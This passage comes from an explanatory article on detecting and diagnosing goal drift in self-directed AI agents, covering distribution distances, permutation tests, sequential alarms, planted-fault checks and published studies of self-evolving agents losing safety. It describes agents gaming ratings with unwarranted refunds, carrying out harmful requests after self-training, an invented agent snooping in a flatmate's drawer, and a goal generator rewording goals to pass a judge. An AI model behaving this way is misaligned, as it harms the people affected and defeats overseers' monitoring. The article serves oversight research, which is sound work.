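Here $\gamma$ is a plan for matching goals in one window with goals in the other, and the distance between the windows is the smallest average distance between matched goals that any plan can achieve. If cooking and inspecting are 1 unit apart, moving 30% of practice from one to the other gives a distance of 0.30. If soup and stew are 0.1 apart, moving 30% between them gives 0.03.

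Of these measures, Wasserstein distance needs the most data. An embedding typically has hundreds of dimensions, and in a space that large even two samples from an unchanged agent lie far apart, because few goals in one window have a close counterpart in the other. This noise falls very slowly as the sample grows. A practical compromise is to sort the goals into families first and use the embeddings only to measure how far apart the families are.

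Energy distance avoids matching altogether. If $X$ and $X'$ are random goals from the early window, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random goals from the late one, then

$$\mathcal{E}(P, Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert$$

If the goal distribution has not changed, goals from different windows are no further apart, on average, than goals from the same window, and the energy distance is zero. In the kitchen, suppose any two families are 1 unit apart and goals within a family are identical. Two goals belong to different families 71% of the time if they come from different windows, and 62% of the time if they come from the same window, whichever window that is. The energy distance is therefore $2 \times 0.71 - 0.62 - 0.62 = 0.18$.

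Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, makes the same comparison with similarities in place of distances:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y)$$

The function $k$, called a kernel, scores how alike two goals are. A common choice is $k(x, y) = \exp(-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical goals and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets the scale of change that MMD detects. If $\sigma$ is very small, only near-duplicates count as similar, and if it is very large, MMD mostly reflects the shift in the average goal. Analysts often set $\sigma$ to the median distance between goals and should then keep it fixed for the whole run.

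The sampling noise in energy distance and in MMD shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of goals, however long the embedding is. Both compare every pair of goals. Two windows of 5,000 goals each give about 50 million pairs, which a computer can still process quickly. For embeddings, energy distance is a sensible default because it doesn't require choosing a kernel width, as MMD does.

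### What averages and diversity scores miss

Instead of computing a distance between goal distributions, researchers often use a simpler statistic, such as a diversity score like entropy or the shift in the average goal embedding. Either can miss a large change entirely.

Entropy, like the Hill numbers used for LMA3, does not depend on which family has which share, so it is 1.485 bits in both of the kitchen agent's windows.

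The average embedding can miss drift when one group of goals splits into two. For example, a scale might place raw food at −1, ordinary cooked dishes at 0 and charred food at +1. The agent begins with every goal at 0. Later, half its goals are raw dishes and half are charred ones. The average is still 0, although the agent has abandoned all its original goals.

The table shows the result of applying each measure to the swap and the split, with all three families 1 unit apart in the swap and a kernel width of 1.

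| Measure | Cooking gives way to inspecting | Ordinary dishes split into raw and charred |
|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy | 0 | 1 bit |
| Shift of the average | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.096 bits | 1 bit |
| Wasserstein | 0.30 | 1 |
| Energy distance | 0.18 | 1 |
| MMD² | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Li, Li and Zhou found that after an initial burst of posts on Moltbook, the average embedding of one day's posts was almost identical to any other day's, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Yet two individual posts from different days had little in common on average. They describe this as a stable centre with a diverse periphery, which is fair. But for embeddings of unit length, the mean similarity across all pairs of posts from two different days equals the dot product of the two daily averages. Both measures therefore depend only on the daily averages and would miss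 a change in topics that left those averages the same.

They also measured how similar each post was to its ten nearest neighbours that day, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions for consecutive days. The divergence soon fell to near zero, which shows that posts stayed about as tightly clustered from one day to the next, but not that the clusters were about the same subjects.

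A distance and a diversity score are more informative together than alone. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) follows long conversations between language models. It interprets a fall in diversity, combined with movement levelling off, as narrowing rather than a change of topic. The models' vocabulary kept growing, so a count of distinct words would have suggested that the conversations were broadening. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies groups of agents debating research proposals. MMD fell from round to round while the proposals spread further apart, so the group had settled on a general direction and was exploring more widely around it.

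### Testing a distance against chance

Any two samples of goals will differ somewhat, so the analyst needs to know how large a distance chance would produce. A permutation test finds out by pooling the goals from both windows, dealing them at random into two new windows of the original sizes, and recomputing the distance. After many such shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

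The test works for every distance in the table. If the kitchen windows hold only 20 goals each, about 21% of shuffles give a total variation distance of 0.30 or more, so the apparent shift could easily be due to chance. With 100 goals each, fewer than one in ten thousand shuffles reach that distance.

Shuffling single goals assumes that each goal is independent of the ones before it, which is rarely true of an autotelic agent. LMA3's generator reads the previous episode before it proposes a goal, so one soup goal is likely to follow another. Similar goals then cluster by chance more than they do in the shuffled data, and the test overstates the evidence for a shift. The usual remedy is to shuffle whole blocks of consecutive goals, each long enough for the influence of one goal on the next to die out. To compare forked branches, the analyst should shuffle whole branches.

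Shuffling can also test whether agents respond to feedback. Li, Li and Zhou measured whether Moltbook agents' later posts became more like their own upvoted posts and less like their downvoted ones, then repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled. The results were almost the same, so the votes had no visible influence on what the agents posted next.

A low p-value shows that the mix of goals changed, which is expected when an agent is learning. Given enough goals, nearly every pair of windows will differ significantly. It is usually more useful to know whether the agent moved further than its control branches did. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) tracks text from eight members of a shared pool over successive generations. For this purpose, it reports a "seed floor", the separation between two runs of the same condition.

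### Watching a run while it happens

Weekly tests for drift will eventually produce a false alarm, even if the agent's goals haven't changed. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but it makes each test less sensitive, and the number of tests in an open-ended run may not be known in advance.

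Sequential methods update a score after every goal instead. The classic one, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), needs the reference distribution $P$ and an example $Q$ of the kind of shift the owner wants to catch. If $g_t$ is the latest goal's family, the score is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \log\frac{Q(g_t)}{P(g_t)}\right)$$

A goal that is more likely after the shift than before raises the score, and one that is less likely lowers it, though never below zero. With the kitchen figures, each inspecting goal raises the score by one step, each cooking goal lowers it by one step, and tidying goals leave it unchanged.

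A higher alarm level causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a shift. If goals are independent draws and the score starts at zero when the shift begins, an alarm at four steps detects the shift after about 11 goals and gives a false alarm about every 200 goals. An alarm at eight steps takes about 24 goals to detect the shift and gives a false alarm about every 8,400 goals. Real goals come in runs, so an owner should set the level by replaying the method on control branches. $P$ and $Q$ also need a small share for "other", or the formula will fail at the first goal from an unlisted family.

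To limit false alarms over a whole run, the owner can keep a running product of the ratios $Q(g_t)/P(g_t)$ and never reset it. If the mix stays at $P$, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often the owner checks. But the product shrinks while the mix stays at $P$, so after a late shift it has to grow back from a small value before it can exceed 20.

### Locating the change and reading the goals

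With families, locating the change is simple subtraction. Cooking fell by 30 percentage points, inspecting rose by 30 and tidying stayed the same.

With embeddings, the analyst can score any goal $x$ by how much more it resembles the late goals $y_j$ than the early goals $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, y_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i)$$

Goals have become more common in regions with high scores and less common in regions with low scores. To find when the change happened, the analyst can split the log at every possible point and keep the split with the largest distance between the goal distributions before and after it. The permutation test must then repeat this search in every shuffle, because the largest distance from a thousand splits will look large even in random data.

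Someone then has to read the goals to see what changed. It is usually enough to read a few dozen chosen at random from the regions that grew and shrank, mixed with some from regions that stayed the same, with all the dates removed. The kitchen agent's new inspecting goals might be about whether the oven is off, or about what the flatmate keeps in the drawer by the bed. The measured distance is the same in both cases, and deciding which shifts are harmful takes further evidence.

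### Movement towards or away from endorsed goals

The distances so far have no direction. To add one, the owner can write down an endorsed mix $P^*$ and compute how much closer the agent has come to it:

$$\Delta = D(P_{\text{early}}, P^*) - D(P_{\text{late}}, P^*)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the agent moved towards the endorsed mix. Suppose the owner wants 40% cooking, 40% tidying and 20% inspecting. The agent's total variation distance from that mix was 0.10 in the early window and is 0.30 in the late one, so $\Delta = -0.20$. If the owner instead wants 20% cooking, 40% tidying and 40% inspecting, the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.10, so $\Delta = +0.20$. The agent has drifted by 0.30 in both cases.

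If $c_{\text{early}}$, $c_{\text{late}}$ and $c^*$ are the average embeddings of the early, late and endorsed goals, there is a similar measure for goals without families:

$$\Delta S = \cos(c_{\text{late}}, c^*) - \cos(c_{\text{early}}, c^*)$$

Li, Li and Zhou used this formula with the average of all Moltbook posts in place of $c^*$. The results centred on zero, so agents were as likely to move away from the average post as towards it.

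When people endorse several kinds of goal, the average of those goals is a risky target. If the owner endorses cooking and tidying, the point halfway between them may correspond to goals the owner never endorsed, like arranging raw vegetables by size. Measuring the distance from each of the agent's goals to the nearest endorsed goal avoids this problem. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) studies a simpler case, in which a model writes practice problems for one hard target problem. Throughout training, it tracks the cosine similarity between each practice problem's text and the target's, but warns that this measures textual relatedness and does not prove that the problems are equivalent.

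It can also help to know whether the agent keeps drifting in the same direction, because steady drift is easier to predict. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* draws an arrow from each member's starting average to its current one, and compares the arrow's direction at each generation with its direction at generation 5. In one condition, the average cosine similarity was 0.755 at generation 1, 0.996 at generation 4 and 0.986 at generation 10. Some similarity is inevitable because each member's arrows start from the same point, but random wandering in a space with many dimensions would give only about 0.45, 0.89 and 0.71. The members therefore drifted in a fairly steady direction.

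### What researchers have measured on self-generated tasks

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large shift in self-generated tasks in theorem proving. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For each statement still unproved, one copy of the model, the Conjecturer, wrote an easier related problem for another copy to practise on. In the full system, a third copy, the Guide, scored each problem for relevance and clarity. In one comparison run, the researchers removed the Guide's score and rewarded the Conjecturer only for problems that were hard but solvable.

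Without the Guide's score, the Conjecturer collapsed into writing long, convoluted problems. Fewer than 10% of the original statements had a conclusion of the form "A or B". Among the Conjecturer's problems, that share rose to over 80% according to a figure caption, and to nearly 100% according to the main text. Conclusions also grew to almost ten times their original length. In the full system, both the share of "or" conclusions and their length stayed close to those of the original statements.

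Bailey and colleagues don't compute a distribution distance, but their figures allow a rough estimate. On this single feature, a rise from 10% to 80% is a total variation distance of 0.70 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.40 bits. Both values measure how far the Conjecturer's problems ended up from the original human-chosen statements, rather than from its own early output.

The model's results gave little indication of such a large shift. The run without the Guide's score produced more solvable problems, and its projected final success rate was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for the full system. The researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

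They identified flaws by repeatedly reading the generated problems during a long test run, then told the Guide to mark down problems with those flaws. An analyst who picks a feature this way should run the significance test on goals outside the sample used to pick it.

No one seems to have published the Jensen–Shannon divergence, MMD, Wasserstein distance or energy distance between early and late goals for agents that are autotelic in the strict sense yet. The closest studies compare posts, proposals or practice problems.

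### The Goal Drift Index

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) propose a Goal Drift Index for systems that repeatedly improve their own work. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B a task, told it what was wrong with its answer, and had it try again for up to 20 cycles. The index compares the current answer with the first one in four ways.

| Part | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
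| Semantic | Embeddings of the two answers, as $(1 - \cos)/2$ | 0.38 |
| Distributional | Recent and original answers' embeddings, by Wasserstein distance | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, code blocks, lists and other formatting | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Word frequencies, by Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.12 |

The index is the weighted sum of the four parts. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements of which answers had drifted, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44. They then tested the method on 189 tasks, 63 in each of three areas.

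| Area | Quality, first and final | Average index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672, 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678, 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Maths problems | 0.689, 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the model improved while drift stayed under control, but the evidence on drift is weaker than it sounds. Although the averages are below the threshold of 0.44, the index has a standard deviation of 0.12 around an overall average of 0.335. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, nearly a fifth of them would be above the threshold. The procedure is also supposed to stop a task whenever the index crosses the threshold, which would hold the averages down. Every run used the safeguards, so it is unclear how much drift they prevented.

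The weights also mean that the semantic part, which can't exceed 1, can contribute at most 0.38 to the index. That isn't enough to trigger the alarm by itself, even if an answer's embedding came to point in exactly the opposite direction. New formatting and vocabulary could push the total over the threshold.

The calibration rests on very few tasks. The paper gives the number as six in one place and 18 in another, and even 18 is a small basis for four weights and a threshold. The paper also reports that 173 of 189 tasks converged, meaning that their quality stopped changing, but gives this as 27.5% in one place and 91.5%, the correct percentage, in another. A figure caption matches the lower figure, stating that 72.5% did not converge. The paper also attributes 117 drops in quality to a single task, although no task ran for more than 20 cycles. Until someone reproduces the results, the numbers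 are best treated as an illustration of the method.

The main problem with using the index for autotelic agents is that it tracks how an agent's answers change on tasks Sahoo and colleagues chose, rather than how the agent's own choice of goals changes. The kitchen agent could score zero by chopping an onion in exactly the same way whenever someone asked, even if the goals it chose for itself moved from cooking to inspecting. An agent that learned a better way to chop would score higher without having changed its goals. Sahoo and colleagues say that the framework works less well on open-ended tasks.

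The four parts could still be useful if an analyst applied them to lists of self-chosen goals from two time windows and reported each part separately. Large lexical drift with little semantic drift would suggest that the generator had mostly changed its phrasing, which a single sum of the four parts would hide.

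## Telling harmful drift from ordinary learning

A distance of zero between early and late goals may sound like the ideal result, but in an open-ended agent it is usually a sign that something has stopped working. The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues shows why. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be an observer's error in predicting the artifact that a system produces at time $T$, after studying everything it produced up to time $t$. For the invented kitchen agent, each artifact could be a goal. The system shows novelty if

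$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if an observer stops studying at time $t$, there is always a later artifact that will be harder for that observer to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so studying a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because nothing gets more surprising once the observer knows how the noise is distributed. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition, because past channels give no clue to the next one.

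If an agent has zero drift, its goals always come from the same mix of goal families, and an observer who has learned that mix will never find later goals harder to predict. Goals could still change within each family, so a measurement that uses coarse families can miss novelty. An alarm that sounds whenever the mix leaves its starting point will therefore probably sound for any open-ended agent that works as intended.

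Comparing a frozen observer with an updated one is more informative. In the three-family kitchen log, where cooking fell from 50% to 20% and inspecting rose from 20% to 50%, a model fitted to the early window has an average error of 1.49 bits per goal on early goals and 1.88 bits on late ones. Refitting the model on the first half of the late window brings its error on the second half back to about 1.49 bits. We would expect this pattern from open-ended learning, though two windows can't show that a condition holds at all times. If refitting had barely helped, the goals would be more like the switching channels, and the owner should look for a fault or an outside influence.

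Neither these errors nor the distances between windows can show whether drift is harmful. But learnability matters for safety when the observers are people. Hughes and colleagues argue that if people can no longer make sense of what a system produces, they can't oversee it, and the system is no longer open-ended for them.

Drift can also stop for reasons unrelated to good behaviour. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated 3D tasks, stays novel for about a month, until it reaches the limits of its task space and network.

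### Five causes of a shift

The tests in this table combine methods from several fields, and they still need a trial on real autotelic agents.

| Cause | Kitchen example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery of earlier goals | The agent boils eggs reliably and moves on to soufflés | See whether success levelled off before practice fell, and compare difficulty within the family |
| Changed environment | The owner stops buying potatoes | Try the old agent in the new kitchen and the new agent in the old one |
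| Changed wording | "Cut" becomes "slice" | Rewrite goals from both windows in one style and measure again |
| Collapse onto a few goals | Most practice goes to stacking saucepans | See whether variety fell, and whether the agent is still improving |
| Movement away from what people endorse | The agent starts searching the flatmate's drawer | Have people label goals from both windows without seeing the dates |

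A shift in an agent's goals can have several causes at once. The agent may start searching drawers because it has mastered cooking, so the owner still needs the endorsement labels after finding an innocent explanation.

To test for mastery, the owner needs a fixed reference, because the agent and its goals both change. One option is to have the early checkpoint attempt cooking goals from both windows. If it succeeds at 60% of the early goals and 15% of the late ones, the cooking goals have become harder, as expected in ordinary progress. If the agent gave up cooking while its success rate was stuck at 40%, mastery doesn't explain the change. The owner could also add new ingredients in some branches, which should bring back an agent that left cooking because it had nothing more to learn.

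*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats a changing environment as an influence from outside the agent's loop, separate from the updated agent and the growing history that shape its next goals. Testing the old and current agents in both the old and new kitchens separates the effect of the environment from the effect of changes in the agent. Suppose the old agent spends 50% of its practice on cooking in the old kitchen and 25% in the new one, while the current agent spends 45% and 20%. The new kitchen lowers cooking's share of practice by 25 percentage points for either agent, while the changes in the agent lower it by only five in either kitchen.

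To control for differences in wording, the same language model should rewrite the goals from both windows. The owner can also have it rewrite early goals in the late style to see how much distance wording alone can create. The model might drop important details, such as by turning both "put the knife in the drawer" and "put the knife in the toaster" into "put the knife away", so people should compare some of the rewrites with the originals.

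A fall in variety can be part of ordinary learning rather than collapse. An agent might spend a month on bread because bread is hard, and its success rate would show that it was still learning. GPT-5's behaviour in the potion game, where it kept brewing a recipe it already knew, is a better example of collapse. Hughes and colleagues warn of a similar problem in broad domains, where an open-ended system may end up pursuing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

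### Drift towards a model's default interests

A goal generator built on a language model may also favour certain subjects regardless of what its owner wants. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a persistent memory and a way to message an operator, and told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its closing notes from one cycle became the input to the next. The 18 runs fell into three patterns.

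| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 read about ant colonies and invented a search algorithm with "negative pheromones". It also wrote a simulation it could not run and found four bugs by working through the code. Opus spent a run on the Ship of Theseus and theories of consciousness. Gemini incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle.

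If the 18 labels had been assigned at random, three or more models would have shown a single pattern across their runs only about 1% of the time. So the consistency is probably not due to chance, but all six models ran at low randomness settings of 0.2 or less, which makes repeated runs more alike. The prompt also described the agents' own cycles and memory, which may have encouraged them to write about themselves.

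Szeider cautions that ten cycles may miss longer-term changes. The island agent that settled into laying out ground patterns did so only in its fifteenth hour. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the study shows a model's initial interests. Applying it to drift is an inference, but a plausible one. As the kitchen agent's memory fills with its generator's own proposals, the owner's examples make up less of each prompt, and the model's preferences may have more influence.

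The owner can test this by running the generator many times with an empty memory and using the resulting mix of goals as a reference distribution. If the agent keeps moving towards that mix, and branches that use a different language model move towards a different one, the original model's default tendencies are a likely cause.

### When safety falls but the goals look fine

An agent can be unsafe even if its goal log looks harmless. The best-known evidence comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve*, in which Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after the models trained on their own coding puzzles with Absolute Zero. The first three columns give the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, and the last gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

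| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

The decline was gradual in the 200-step runs of the two 7B models but sudden in a simulated customer-service agent that learned from stored experiences. That agent's safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Each check used only ten test queries, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain.

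Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, an agent based on UI-TARS-7B-DPO that learns to use a computer by practising self-generated tasks of increasing difficulty. On 140 risky tasks, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. For example, it had refused to edit a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but after training it did so. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because SEAgent also got much better at ordinary tasks, such as word processing (from 4.4% to 31.8%). But a separate measure of unsafe intentions, which doesn't require the agent to finish the task, also got worse in most categories.

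These results measure safety behaviour, not goal distributions. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the puzzles from the 7B Coder's training. People would presumably have endorsed nearly all of that practice, so the endorsed share would have stayed close to 100% while safety fell. When the researchers instead trained the original model to imitate its correct solutions, its HarmBench score fell further, to 52.25%.

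Later studies found similar declines. The Qwen models in the table had little safety training to lose, but Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started from three small instruction-tuned models that refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of Absolute Zero or another self-training method, the models refused only about 70–75%, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps. Liu and colleagues propose holding steady the internal features that drive refusals, which are fewer than 2% of the total, and letting everything else change. A drift alarm could similarly set tight limits on a few forbidden goal families and loose limits elsewhere.

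*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) is the closest study to the kitchen example. Its household agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, and their weights never changed. All seven models then carried out harmful household instructions more often than before. The rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the agents kept adding experience as they worked, no model returned to its initial level of safety.

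Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the stored experience describes how to get things done but rarely when to hold back. Replacing the experience with extra instructions of the same length mostly removed the effect, so longer prompts weren't the main cause. As with SEAgent, though, greater skill accounts for part of the rise. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the experience had mainly fixed formatting errors that had stopped the agent from completing the task.

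Das and colleagues criticise earlier before-and-after comparisons for not ruling out chance and other causes. Across all the test tasks their search generated, self-modifying agents failed a safety check in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for the unmodified copies. On 242 of those tasks, only the unmodified copy failed. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that self-modification caused it, although the overall difference is far too large to be due to chance.

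They also measured how much the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, had changed. The energy distance between modified and unmodified agents was 0.057 for safety-related steps and 0.023 for reasoning in general. Most kinds of reasoning had hardly changed, so a single overall distance could have hidden the larger change in safety-related reasoning.

### The return test

The owner can also judge a shift by testing whether the agent can return to its mix of goals from an earlier window. The owner forks the current checkpoint and asks the treated branches, but not the controls, to resume that mix. If one request isn't enough, the owner tries stronger interventions in new branches, such as a standing instruction in every prompt, then injected goals at 5%, 10% and 20% of episodes, then changes to the selection weights or goal memory. The main result is the weakest intervention that restores the earlier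 mix to within sampling error. The owner also records how many episodes the return took and whether the mix lasts after the intervention ends.

Competence should be scored separately. An agent that used to pass 90% of cooking tests might pass only 60% when it returns to cooking. If it gets back to 90% after 300 episodes, while a fresh agent needs 3,000, it has kept much more of its skill than the 60% suggested. Some loss is likely, since *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lose earlier abilities as their tasks shift, whether they adapt by changing their model, memory, skills or workflow. It also reports that methods for preserving those abilities help substantially.

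Restoring an old checkpoint doesn't count as a return, because it discards everything the agent has learned since. Keeping a tested way to restore one is still a sensible precaution, and Shao and colleagues recommend it.

An agent that selects goals by learning progress may do badly on this test simply because it has mastered the old goals. It has little left to learn from them, so the owner may have to intervene constantly to keep it pursuing them. Requesting a different mix of goals that the agent hasn't mastered would show whether it is hard to steer in general.

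The nearest published results are two attempts to restore lost safety, both only partly successful. Shao and colleagues gave the self-trained 7B base model a short round of safety training, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75% and recovered 72% of the loss. For the coding agent that had accumulated written strategies, they added an instruction to treat its memories as references rather than rules. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering only 28% of the drop from the original 99.4%. The two repairs differ too much to compare directly.

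### Is reversible drift tolerable?

One reason to tolerate reversible drift is that it lets the agent explore. Nobody can predict which new goals will prove useful, but a change for the worse does little harm if a single request restores the old mix of goals within a few hundred episodes. Reversibility is also easier to test than the value of every new goal, which people may disagree about.

However, restoring the agent's goals doesn't undo what it did in the meantime, such as reading the flatmate's diary. A successful return test can also go out of date, and a series of small shifts may be hard to reverse even if each one was easy to reverse at the time. The agent might also regain its goals but not its caution, since the household agents became less safe without ever practising a harmful task.

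Irreversible drift can be harmless too. An agent that has learned to cook may never go back to just opening and closing the fridge, and nothing useful is lost. Tolerating reversible drift in a simulator therefore seems reasonable, as long as the owner repeats the return test and checks forbidden goals separately. Reversibility should matter much less in a real kitchen, where practice has consequences.

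### Why every control branch moved

In the invented fork experiment, all five control branches moved about 0.30 from the pre-fork mix of goals but ended up only about 0.05 apart. Random shifts would have gone in different directions, so the cause must be something the branches share, such as the checkpoint, the selection rule or the generator. The shift is systematic but not necessarily harmful, because a selection rule that works as designed will move every copy away from the same mastered goals.

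All five branches could share a fault, so their agreement doesn't make the shift safe either. Comparing treated and control branches wouldn't reveal it, because the comparison subtracts whatever the two groups have in common. The owner therefore has to investigate how the controls themselves moved.

Suppose the simulated kitchen and the language model stayed the same throughout, so a changed environment can't explain the drift. Rewriting all the goals in one style reduces the distance between the goal distributions only from 0.30 to 0.27, so wording explains little of it. The variety of goals has hardly changed. Of the 27 percentage points of practice that moved, 20 came from families of goals where success had already levelled off above 90%, and the practice went to harder recipes and tidying goals that people endorse.

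The other seven points shifted from half-learned recipes to inspecting. This shift disappears in five new branches that use a different language model as the generator, so it probably reflects the original model's default tendencies. People endorse only a third of the new inspecting goals, and several of the rest involve the flatmate's drawer. The owner could reasonably leave the harder recipes and tidying alone, ban searching the drawer, and run a return test on the half-learned recipes.

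## Checking the measurements and reading them together

The kitchen agent's owner needs sound measurements to decide which shifts to leave alone. A measure that finds no fault may just be unable to detect one. One way to check is to build agents with known faults and see whether each measure detects them.

### Planting faults

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how strongly a language model follows its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during training. To check their measure, they first trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. A sound measure should show which authority each copy was trained to please.

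The first version of the test taught each copy of the model that one authority preferred a particular coding style, then measured how much the copy's code changed. The change was about the same for every authority, because the copies assumed that the authorities agreed with one another. For example, the copy trained to please the leadership learned that EU law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

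In the second version, the models learned that two authorities wanted opposite styles, and the measure identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy rather than the measure, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and separate checks showed that this copy had learned its role least well. This is plausible, but an explanation found after a miss supports the measure less than a correct result would. It is better to confirm that a fault is present before running the measure.

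This is easier with a goal generator, because a short script can alter its output before the agent receives it. The owner of the invented kitchen agent could write three such scripts. The first moves one percentage point of practice from soup to baking every thousand episodes. The second enforces a ban for 5,000 episodes, then stops. The third renames goals without changing what the agent does.

No one seems to have published detection rates for these measures on autotelic agents. The rates below are calculated for the kitchen under ideal conditions, where goals are independent and healthy branches differ only through sampling. The labels are perfect except in the ban tests, where the judge wrongly flags 1% of innocent episodes. An agent that has lost the ban is assumed to break it 37% of the time, the rate in the email experiment by Wang and colleagues.

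| Measure | Planted fault | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift between adjacent 1,000-episode windows | Soup gives way to baking, one point per 1,000 episodes | 7% | 5% |
| Drift from a window 5,000 episodes earlier | The same | 61% | 5% |
| Drift from a window 10,000 episodes earlier | The same | 99% | 5% |
| Ban test, one tempting situation | The agent has lost the ban | 37% | 1% |
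| Ban test, 100 situations, alarm at five violations | The same | over 99% | 0.3% |
| Endorsed share, 683 labels per branch | Five points of practice move to unendorsed goals | 60% | 5% |
| Uptake, 2,000 proposals per branch | Table-laying rises from 1% to 2% of proposals | 74% | 5% |

Comparing adjacent windows is nearly useless for detecting slow drift, because it raises an alarm almost as often when nothing has changed as when there is drift. Slow faults are therefore worth planting. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that goals can shift gradually and cause only subtle changes in behaviour.

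Real false-alarm rates will be higher. The control branches in the fork experiment moved 0.30 from their starting mix through ordinary learning, so an alarm set for sampling noise alone would have gone off in all of them. The owner should set the alarm level from healthy branches. If the level is the largest distance among 20 of them, another healthy branch has about a one-in-21 chance of exceeding it. Checking the false-alarm rate requires more branches, and even no alarms in another 20 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

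For the ban that lapses after 5,000 episodes, when the tests are run matters more than how sensitive they are. With tests at 500, 2,000 and 8,000 episodes, the agent passes the first two and fails the third, which comes 3,000 episodes after the lapse. An owner who stopped testing after the second would miss the lapse.

When the script only renames goals, the true drift is zero and any alarm is false. Suppose tidying makes up 30% of practice and the script changes "tidy" to "put in order" everywhere. A distance based on verb stems comes to 0.30, the same as for the agent's real shift from cooking to inspecting, while a distance based on action sequences stays at zero. A broken measure that always returned zero would also pass this test, so the owner should also test the reverse case, in which the goal is still called "tidy the kitchen" but the agent starts emptying the flatmate's drawer.

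### When a measure becomes a training target

Passing these tests doesn't protect a measure once the agent trains on it. Suppose the owner starts rewarding the generator for its endorsed share, as scored by a model judge that reads goal descriptions. The judge rejects "search the flatmate's drawer" but accepts "check that the kitchen linen is complete", which leads the agent to search the same drawer. This can happen without the generator planning to deceive anyone. It produces many wordings, and those the judge accepts earn reward and fill the memory from which it writes its next proposals.

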